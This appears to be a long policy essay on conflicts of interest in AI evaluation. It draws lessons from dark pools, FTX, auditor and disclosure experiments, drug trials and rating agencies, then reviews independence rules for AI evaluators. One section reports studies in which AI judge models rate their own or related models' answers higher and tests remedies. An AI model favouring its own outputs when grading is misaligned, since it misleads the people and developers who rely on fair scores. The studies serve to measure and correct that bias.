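| MiCA, Article 76(5) | Banned | Not mentioned; a separate article covers conflicts of interest |
| SEC's Form ATS-N | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed if disclosed |

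The United States lets a dark pool's operator and its affiliates trade in the pool, but requires disclosure. Pipeline and ITG had to file an older document, Form ATS, which the SEC kept confidential, so customers could not have read even an honest filing. Since 2019, alternative trading systems for exchange-listed stocks have had to file Form ATS-N, which the SEC publishes on its website. The operator has to state whether its own trading desks and affiliates can trade in the pool, whether they get the same services as everyone else, whether customers can refuse to trade with them, and who can see confidential orders.

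These questions cover nearly everything that Pipeline concealed. But the form has no question about what share of the trading the affiliate does, and "an affiliate may trade here" means something very different at 2% than at 97.5%. The answers can also be wrong if the person who fills in the form doesn't know the truth. ITG's compliance department would probably have written, in good faith, that Omega had no access to customers' orders.

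American crypto exchanges have had fewer specific rules. FTX had never registered with the CFTC, which sued it under the general ban on fraud in commodity markets. The CFTC can use that ban against an exchange that lies about an affiliate's privileges, but usually after customers have lost money. LedgerX, an FTX subsidiary that was registered with the CFTC, had to keep customers' funds separate and stayed solvent when the rest of the group collapsed.

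In 2023 the SEC accused the exchange Binance of letting a trading firm owned by its founder inflate trading volumes on its American platform, but it dropped the case in 2025. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, which would put much of crypto trading under the CFTC, and a Senate committee advanced its own bill in January 2026. Whether such rules would prevent another case like Alameda depends largely on whether they cover companies with the same owner as the exchange.

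Whether an exchange's affiliate should trade on it has become a pressing question in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcomes of elections, matches and other events. The exchange Kalshi has an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, that acts as a market maker on it, continually offering to buy and sell contracts. The Commodity Exchange Act does not forbid this, but it requires registered exchanges to minimise conflicts of interest in their decisions. The rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) also require exchanges to give impartial access to their markets.

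The CFTC has been writing new rules for prediction markets throughout 2026. Gambling and financial interests fiercely opposed its first proposal, published in June, according to Marquez (2026) in *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*. In October the agency proposed writing its claim of exclusive jurisdiction over the markets into its rules, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. It has also finalised a reporting rule. From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to report event contracts in the same way as futures and collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. These data could help the CFTC see how often an affiliate trades against the public and how much it wins, but the rule doesn't limit what the affiliate may do.

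### The case for affiliates

A new market struggles to attract buyers and sellers because each group stays away until the other is there. An affiliate can solve this by always offering to trade, and it may be the only firm willing to do so in a market that could fail within a year. Pipeline created its affiliate for this reason. According to an internal memo from June 2004, the affiliate was supposed to keep the screen active and make sure that early customers' orders got filled.

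The affiliate at first lost money on its trades, about $19.7 million from 2004 to 2006, so customers as a group were probably getting good prices from it in those years. Pipeline treated the losses as a marketing cost. By June 2007, Pipeline said it had more than 500 firms as customers. Judging by these figures, the affiliate helped build a market.

The affiliate remained necessary, though. If its only purpose had been to get trading started, its share of trading should have fallen steeply as customers arrived, but it was still about 80% in 2007. The affiliate may itself have slowed that decline. When it filled a buyer's order in the first minute, a seller who arrived in the tenth minute could no longer trade with that buyer. There is no comparable dark pool without an affiliate, so it is unclear how many of the affiliate's trades customers would have made with each other.

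FTX also grew quickly with help from its affiliate Alameda. FTX said its daily futures trading often exceeded $100 million in June 2019, within months of its launch. Alameda offered to trade coins that few others wanted to handle. But according to the CFTC's complaint, some of the liquidity Alameda provided was fictitious. Alameda could sell coins it didn't have, and FTX would credit them to the customer even though its wallets held none. Alameda and a few other firms could also place orders before a new coin was listed, so that the market looked busy when it opened.

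The argument doesn't apply to ITG, whose dark pool, POSIT, was more than 20 years old. ITG started its Omega trading desk to find new sources of revenue, and the desk traded about 262 million shares in POSIT. POSIT handled 5.6 billion shares in the first quarter of 2015. If its volume was similar in 2010 and 2011, Omega took part in only about 1% of the trading.

None of the privileges in these cases was needed to supply liquidity. Pipeline's affiliate could have offered to trade without its special data feed, and Alameda could have made markets without a right to unlimited withdrawals. Without these privileges, the affiliates would have lost more money or traded less, and the exchanges would have had to pay for that openly. Exchanges can also pay independent market makers, usually by charging them lower fees in return for a duty to keep offering prices. This may cost more at first, but it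 gives the exchange less reason to rig its rules in the trading firm's favor.

### How far the comparison holds for AI tests

A leaderboard holds no deposits, so its operator can't steal them as FTX did. Its users lose money only indirectly, for instance by buying a worse model. Misconduct could also be harder to detect. FTX's fraud left an $8 billion gap that became impossible to hide when customers asked for their money. An operator that copies a secret answer key or a rival's test results leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. In that respect, the copying would resemble Project Omega, which ITG's customers had no obvious way to discover.

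FTX's secret exemption, "Allow Negative", was a setting on one account, so customers couldn't have learned about it from FTX's published rules. A leaderboard operator could likewise secretly exempt one developer from a limit on private variants, a filter on suspicious votes or the rule for retiring old models. Arena's published scoring code, for example, can't show whether a setting on Arena's servers gave one company's model extra battles. To detect such exemptions, an outside inspector would need the live settings for every contestant and a log of when they changed.

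Many AI operators can also see the equivalent of other people's orders. A developer that tests an unreleased model on a leaderboard reveals roughly how good its next product is and when it may appear. An operator with its own model, or one that wanted to help an investor's company, could use this information to decide whether to launch early or delay. A bounty host that sells safety filters sees attacks before its competitors do. Omega's history suggests that a simple test of an information barrier at such a company is whether anyone works on both sides of it. ITG's written policy was clear enough, but the man it was supposed to restrain ran both the dark pool and the trading desk.

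Pipeline's affiliate knew the formula for the 20-minute average and could satisfy it while customers paid more. A company that designs an AI test and also enters a model is in a similar position, because it chooses how to measure success. Trades are easier to check independently, since anyone with the records can also compare a trade with the market price when the order arrived. AI models often have no second measure that everyone accepts.

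The liquidity argument for trading affiliates is much weaker for leaderboards. A new exchange can't force anyone to trade, but a new leaderboard can rank most released models by buying access to them. Voting sites mainly lack voters, and entering the operator's own model attracts few. An operator's entries can still be useful as baselines, as in Metaculus's forecasting contests, but a baseline doesn't need access to secret questions or competitors' results.

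The comparison with financial exchanges is least encouraging on enforcement. The SEC could punish Pipeline and ITG because American rules already required dark pools to protect customers' orders and describe their operations to the regulator. Even so, ITG's penalty came more than five years after Omega's first trade. Leaderboard operators have no comparable duties, and no regulator routinely inspects their logs. If an operator breaks a promise of equal treatment, a contestant might sue or complain to a consumer protection agency, but it would first need evidence held by the operator.

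Copying the financial bans word for word would also miss some of the most important ties in AI. A ban that covers companies in the same group, like the one in MiFID II's Article 20(1), would apply to Google's Gemini entries on Kaggle. It probably wouldn't apply to Meta's non-voting stake in Scale AI, or to ARC Prize and Ndea, which share only their founders. It wouldn't affect Arena's sales to the labs it ranks.

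## Experiments on biased graders, disclosure and auditor pay

To measure how much harm a different rule would have prevented, researchers have to compare similar people, companies or models under different conditions. Legal cases such as Pipeline and FTX can't provide that comparison. Researchers have made such comparisons many times with AI judge models, and less often with human advisers and auditors.

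### Judge models that rank their own answers

When an operator enters its own model in a test and also uses it as the judge, the model grades both its own answers and its competitors'. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models tended to rate their own summaries higher than those of other models. This tendency, called *self-preference*, is hard to measure, since a model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best.

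Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got around this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. They took eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and had each one answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

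self-preference = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote it)

An excellent answer gets a good rank from every judge, so comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer cancels out its quality. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model and 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The published averages imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. An operator that used Sol as its only judge would therefore move Sol from the middle of the ranking to near the top.

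GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing answers, even though it gave them lower marks than the other judges did. Its marks were low because it marked harshly in general, so comparing only the marks would have wrongly suggested that it was biased against itself.

Judge models also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested older open models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. The average difference across the four families was 6.7 points. When a panel included a judge from the same family as one of the two candidates,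 18.5% of the results differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family.

A more obvious comparison, between each judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, would have misled the researchers. Qwen would have looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

### Favouritism or poor judgement

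Some apparent self-preference is just bad judging. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge would vote for itself anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same competitor, and repeated the vote:

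true self-preference = P(votes for its own losing answer) − P(votes for another model's losing answer)

Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments remained after this test. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own losing answer 37.6% of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, but that was only 4.9 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' losing answers. On news summaries, the kind of task used in the 2024 study, GPT-4 voted for its own losing answers less often than for other models'. More of the measured bias often remained in larger models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B still favored its own losing answers by 19.3 points, although that figure comes from just 50 questions.

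This objection is strong against studies that count how often a judge wrongly picks its own answer. It is weaker against Ansari and colleagues' results, because random errors would pull a judge's best answers down as well as its worst answers up. But their measure can't separate favouritism from a sincere difference of opinion. A model that would prescribe drug A will probably recommend it in its answer and then rank that answer highly, and it may be right. A review by doctors could show how often this happens, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed one.

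Other researchers have used human ratings to control for quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon (2025) collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one. They then estimated how many more points a judge gave its own answers than other answers that people had rated equally good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. Awuni and colleagues also added human verdicts to their analysis, and the family effect barely changed. But their two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the answers, so this control could have missed small differences in quality.

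Not all of the evidence shows that AI judges favor their own output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) reports a test of ten judge models in which the apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that could barely tell good work from bad. A more flexible analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average effect, but it found large differences between judges. An operator therefore needs to measure the bias of the judge it uses.

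Self-preference is easiest to isolate on tasks that a computer can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges lists of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a text contained no commas or a program passed a given test. When GPT-5 judged computer programs, it judged 97% of the tests correctly. It rarely marked a failed test as passed, even for its own programs, but it was 20 times as likely to do so for its own programs as for others.

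On OpenAI's HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of five judges from different developers did. For comparison, o3 originally led Grok 3 by 6 points on the test. Subtracting the 4 points from o3's score would not be a valid correction, because the judge for those results was GPT-4.1, which may have a different bias.

### Judges that favour their students

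A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones, and the small models pick up the larger ones' habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias of that name, which arises when the larger model, or a related one, later judges the small one.

"Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-judge" tests whether AI judges favor models trained on their own answers. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two smaller student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were then trained on each set of answers. The students competed in pairs on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, with their teachers as judges. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under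 the two teachers.

When GPT-4o's student was compared with Gemini's, the average leakage score was 23.6% for the Mistral models and 27.9% for the Qwen models. If a student won half its comparisons on average, a score of 23.6% would mean that it won about 62% when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. But GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias when judging each other's students. All the large effects involved Gemini, so the size of the leak depends on which models are used.

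The bias also became weaker as the relationship between the judge and the teacher became more distant:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers (different prompts) | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

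The judges mostly did no better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. A small program trained to identify the teacher was right 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher's style. The judges seem to have responded to these traces without being able to identify the student.

An operator with no model of its own on the platform and no financial ties can still publish biased results. Developers must get data from Arena to train on its conversations, but anyone can buy answers from a commercial model and train on them. Few developers say which models' answers they have trained on, so a register of owners and customers wouldn't reveal this connection.

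### Remedies for biased judges

Hiding the contestants' names does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues labelled the answers to 200 questions with the contestants' names, the judges' preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges had evidently been responding to the content of the answers.

Disguising the answers has had mixed results. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, which made judges less likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. But when they had the judge rewrite its competitor's answer so that both would have the same style, the bias came back, because the judge now chose the answer it agreed with. In experiments by Li and colleagues, removing stylistic habits from the students' answers cut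 leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but simple paraphrasing didn't help a GPT-4 judge agree with human verdicts.

Detailed marking criteria don't solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same self-preference without their five criteria (1.26 places) as with them. However, Pombal and colleagues found much more bias when judges compared two answers directly than when they marked each answer against a list.

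Panels of judges from different model families are the most practical remedy. Pombal and colleagues' panel of five families was less biased than its members and at least as accurate, although some bias remained. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses small judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The panel's average self-preference was small and came mainly from the Google judge, and its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional annotators. According to *CoEval* (2026), which describes a system for building custom tests, using judges from different families matters more than using many judges.

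Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of a biased vote but doesn't eliminate it. In Ansari and colleagues' panel of eight, Sol's vote for itself improved its average rank by 2.94/8, or about 0.37 places. Sol came fourth with an average of 4.30, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. If we leave out every judge's rank for its own answers, Sonnet moves ahead, at about 4.47 to Sol's 4.67. Ideally, a judge wouldn't see its own answers, because ranking them higher also pushes other answers down.

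Panels are also less independent than they look. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r. The standard formula is

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one item on average. A mixed panel therefore protects better against favouritism towards one company than against mistakes that most models make.

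An operator can also measure a judge's bias and correct for it. Li and colleagues adjusted a GPT-4 judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which cut its bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias only to 15.6, and telling it to be fair didn't help.

These results apply directly to AI evaluation because the experiments used the same kind of judge that operators use. They don't show that any operator chose a judge to help itself. An operator may use its own model because the model is cheap or accurate, and the bias can be unintentional. The operator can check for bias by having a few other models judge the same answers. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 120 answers would be enough to detect a small-to-medium difference in marks.

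### Auditors in Gujarat

Payment can bias human evaluators too. The best experiment on this took place in Gujarat, an Indian state that requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Normally a factory chooses and pays the auditor who measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator, so an auditor who reports violations may lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. Out of 473 factories, they randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Because chance decided which factories changed systems, any large difference between the groups afterwards probably came from the new rules. These had three main parts:

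- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, whatever the auditor reported. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements (called back-checks).

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

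Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but according to independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the readings the auditors reported were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a pollution standard when it didn't. If auditors had previously passed 30 of every 100 violations, they would now pass 6. (Harvard Business School's summary for managers, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, understates the effect by saying that audits under the old system were "80% more likely" to be falsely positive. In this example, they were five times as likely.) Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing them with more honest people.

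Factories in the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. Reducing pollution became more worthwhile once a factory could no longer count on a false report.

The experiment tested a package of changes, so it can't show which one produced the result. Fear of back-checks alone may have made auditors honest, or the fixed fee may have mattered most because auditors could then afford to take real measurements. Separating the effects of the three main parts would have required eight groups of factories, one for each combination. An operator that copied only the central pool couldn't count on getting the same result.

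The closest parallel in AI is a developer that chooses and pays an outside company to test its model, which is why some reformers want to pay evaluators from a shared fund. Random back-checks would also suit many AI tests, because a second team can rerun a sample of the questions on the same version of the model.

Other conditions in Gujarat would be harder to reproduce. The law required the factories to have audits, and the regulator could punish polluters. Gujarat also had enough auditors with similar skills to assign them at random. Only a few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so random assignment might produce a neutral evaluator who lacks the right expertise. Honest experts can also disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, because there is no clear legal limit like the one for a smoke reading.

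The experiment also provides little evidence about house entries, because Gujarat's auditors wanted to keep their clients but didn't own competing factories. A central pool would remove the pressure to please a client, but not an operator's interest in its own model.

### Advisers who admit a conflict

Disclosure is much cheaper than reorganising a market. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, but their own research gives reasons for caution.

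In the best-known experiment, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), participants playing clients guessed the value of a jar of coins that they had seen only briefly from a distance. Advisers examined the jar more closely and suggested a value. Clients earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their client was accurate, but others earned more when the client guessed high. The researchers told some clients about this conflict of interest but not others.

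Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Disclosure thus raised the advice by about $4, but clients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $3 more than clients who didn't. The informed clients guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 among the uninformed clients, and earned less.

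Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, or because they feel that a warning has given them permission to be biased. They tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain and colleagues, 2011) and found that showing clients biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. For an AI leaderboard, that would mean printing an independent score next to the operator's score for its own model.

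Later experiments give conflicting results on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratory studies where the adviser is obviously lying. Real bias is usually less obvious, and biased advisers often believe what they are saying. An operator that sincerely thinks its own model does well on the most important tasks is more like these advisers.

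A one-off experiment with strangers also leaves out reputation, which matters a great deal to an operator that publishes rankings every week. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* added reputation to a similar game with coin jars. It found that mandatory disclosure could still make the bias worse, and that disclosure might be unnecessary when advisers had to compete for clients. Arena and Artificial Analysis compete for readers, but competition corrects bias only if readers can eventually find out who was right. Clients in the game could learn the value of the coins, but buyers of AI models often can't check whether a ranking was right.

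All these experiments tested only disclosures in which an adviser admits to having an interest. An operator can also disclose what it did, for example by publishing every private test or the code that calculates its scores. Readers don't have to guess how much to discount such records, because someone can check them. The coin-jar results are therefore a good reason to doubt the value of a statement such as "our investors include companies we rank", but not the value of publishing logs.

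### Drug companies that test their own drugs

Like many AI developers, drug companies pay for tests of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers studies that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research that had other sponsors.

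The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* reported that industry-funded studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded studies would. The conclusions of industry-funded studies also matched their own results less often. The reviewers found no clear difference in reported harms.

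Sponsors weren't assigned at random, so this doesn't prove that sponsorship causes favourable results. A company may pay for large trials only when it already expects the drug to work. But the usual measures of a study's quality, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, didn't explain the difference. A company can run a trial that does well on these measures and still gain an advantage by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's. An AI developer can similarly choose tasks that suit its model, and an outside audit of the grading wouldn't reveal it.

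The size of the effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI leaderboards. A drug trial usually compares one product with one or two alternatives, and a company can leave disappointing trials unpublished. A leaderboard may rank hundreds of models, whose developers will complain about a test that treats them badly. But the gap between results and conclusions probably has an equivalent, since an announcement can make a small lead on one benchmark sound like general superiority. It therefore helps to look at the scores before reading the press release.

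### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years Moody's depended on issuers' fees and S&P didn't.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and in effect calculated

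change = (S&P − Moody's, after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before 1974)

Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's controls for anything that affected both agencies, such as a recession. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid both. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the bond was riskier. If S&P had become more generous to all issuers, it should have raised its other ratings too.

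*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. Higher ratings might therefore reflect better information rather than leniency, perhaps because a company that pays for a rating also shares more about its finances. Both explanations could be true, since an agency might learn more about all its clients and still be lenient with the most valuable ones.

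The same ambiguity would arise if a paying developer's score rose on an AI test, because the operator might have been lenient or the developer might have helped it set up the model properly. Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, so researchers could use Jiang and colleagues' method to check. They would compare customers' positions on Arena with their positions on an independent ranking, before and after the sales began, and do the same for developers that bought nothing. They would need a list of customers and dates, which Arena could publish without revealing private scores.

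This comparison would have less data than the one on bonds. S&P and Moody's rated many of the same bonds, whereas AI has only a few large developers. Bonds also either get repaid or default, so researchers can check the ratings against the outcomes. A developer's fees may matter more to an AI evaluation platform than one issuer's fees did to a rating agency, which would make the temptation stronger.

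Ownership has also been linked to favourable ratings. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two investors had important holdings more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment, and better information at Moody's didn't explain it.

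Some of Arena's investors are in a similar position, though they probably hold much smaller stakes. The Moody's study doesn't show that anyone ordered a higher rating, but it does suggest that an ownership limit should cover both contestants and investors who own part of a contestant.

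## Independence rules written for AI evaluators

Since late 2025, evaluators, AI developers and governments have been writing rules on who counts as an independent judge of an AI model. Most of these rules concern *third-party evaluation*, in which an outside organisation examines one developer's models and reports on their risks, often using access that the public doesn't have. The drafters had risk reports in mind more than leaderboards, but the rules cover the same ties of ownership, payment and employment, and a leaderboard operator could adopt several of them.

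### What evaluators promise under AEF-1

The most detailed text is AEF-1, a standard and checklist published on 4 December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators wrote the rules they now apply to themselves.

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman went through the 19-page standard a year later. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes or describes four of its provisions on independence:

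- Under section 2.2, the developer of the tested system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Under section 2.4, the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
- Under section 2.4(3), the evaluator discloses equity ties, including a stake that a competitor of the tested developer holds in the evaluator.
- Under section 2.4(5), the evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

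AEF-1 also covers the recusal of people with conflicts of interest and pay that depends on the results.

Of the four provisions above, only the one on control can disqualify an evaluator. An evaluator that discloses a conflict has met the other three. The control provision covers only control that the developer actually exercised. Under a literal reading, a developer that owned 60% of an evaluator but never gave it an instruction "did not exercise" control, even though it could have replaced the evaluator's managers at any time during the assessment. Only the disclosure rules would apply to that ownership.

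### The September 2026 letter

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. The Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, which more than 100 people signed at first. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
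2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that continues even if they reach such conclusions.
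5. Evaluators get the access of a senior employee who does comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Under the first condition, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and the evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

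The letter goes further than AEF-1 on ownership. It concerns who owns or governs the evaluator, whether or not the owner interferes. It also refers to frontier AI companies in general, so it covers an owner that competes with the company under assessment. But it sets no threshold for "significant", and "owned" could mean wholly owned or could include a 5% stake. The letter is a set of requests to AI companies, with no checklist and nobody to enforce it.

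Some signatories would gain from the policy they recommend. They include the heads of organisations that sell or provide evaluations, who would have more work if every leading developer embedded several evaluators. Micah Hill-Smith, who signed in a personal capacity, runs Artificial Analysis, which sells private benchmarking to AI developers. If a developer was a large enough customer, the letter's terms would keep Artificial Analysis from embedding there. The signatories also include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have no obvious commercial interest.

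### Anthropic's first choices

Anthropic announced its own arrangements four weeks later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as the first team to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

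Anthropic describes an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company it evaluates and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. The same evaluator can count as independent or not depending on whether this test or the Forum's letter is applied.

Accenture probably passes Anthropic's test, since a consultancy with annual revenue of about $70 billion hardly depends on one AI developer. In December 2025, however, Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If that partnership still operates on a similar scale, it is "other significant commercial business", which is a problem under the letter. Accenture also has a conflict of interest because a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt a product it helps its clients adopt, though there is no evidence that this has affected its work.

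Even if Hugging Face held no Anthropic shares, it would still have two shareholders, Google and Amazon, that compete with Anthropic and are large investors in it. AEF-1 would require Hugging Face to disclose the competitors' stakes. How the letter would apply depends on whether a minority shareholding counts as ownership.

### The case against the Forum

In late November, Bak-Coleman (2026) published the first of two critical essays, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which maps the links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. According to the essay, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. One example is Page Hedley, who worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and as an AI programme director at the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the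 Forum.

The essay compares this arrangement to a hypothetical one in which a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" pays for the inspectors of BP and Shell. The comparison is a fair test of readers' intuitions, but it leaves out that many people who fund AI evaluators say they do so because they think AI is dangerous. A funder with that belief might welcome an alarming report, and could still bias an evaluator towards exaggerating the danger.

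Bak-Coleman says the argument is about structure, not anyone's intentions. The map therefore shows conflicts of interest but does not show self-dealing. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map and invited corrections.

Bak-Coleman reports that people involved in the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1, and that this led to the second essay, on 3 December. The essay argues that the standard has serious loopholes and ignores the research on conflicts of interest in other fields. It opens with an invented case in which a brother and sister start an AI company. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father, who has also invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. According to the essay, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these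 conflicts.

That claim is right about the wording of the checklist's employment question, but the general duty in section 2.4 is wider. Anyone who applied it honestly would have to disclose the job offer, the father's money and probably the sister's shares as "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and an evaluator that left out the sister's shares could say that it had completed the whole checklist truthfully.

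### Past jobs and future ones

The employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation, so an evaluator who left the developer a month before it, or joins a month after, can truthfully answer "no". Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

Two of the essay's cases involve past work. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but his earlier job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist. A former employee may still own shares in the company, or may have left on bad terms, so readers can't assume whether any bias would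 be for or against it. That uncertainty is a reason to disclose past work, but it doesn't show that either man's work was biased.

The third case is METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR correctly answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, but it also recorded the discussions in its disclosures about the process. Bak-Coleman's link for the case leads to that disclosure.

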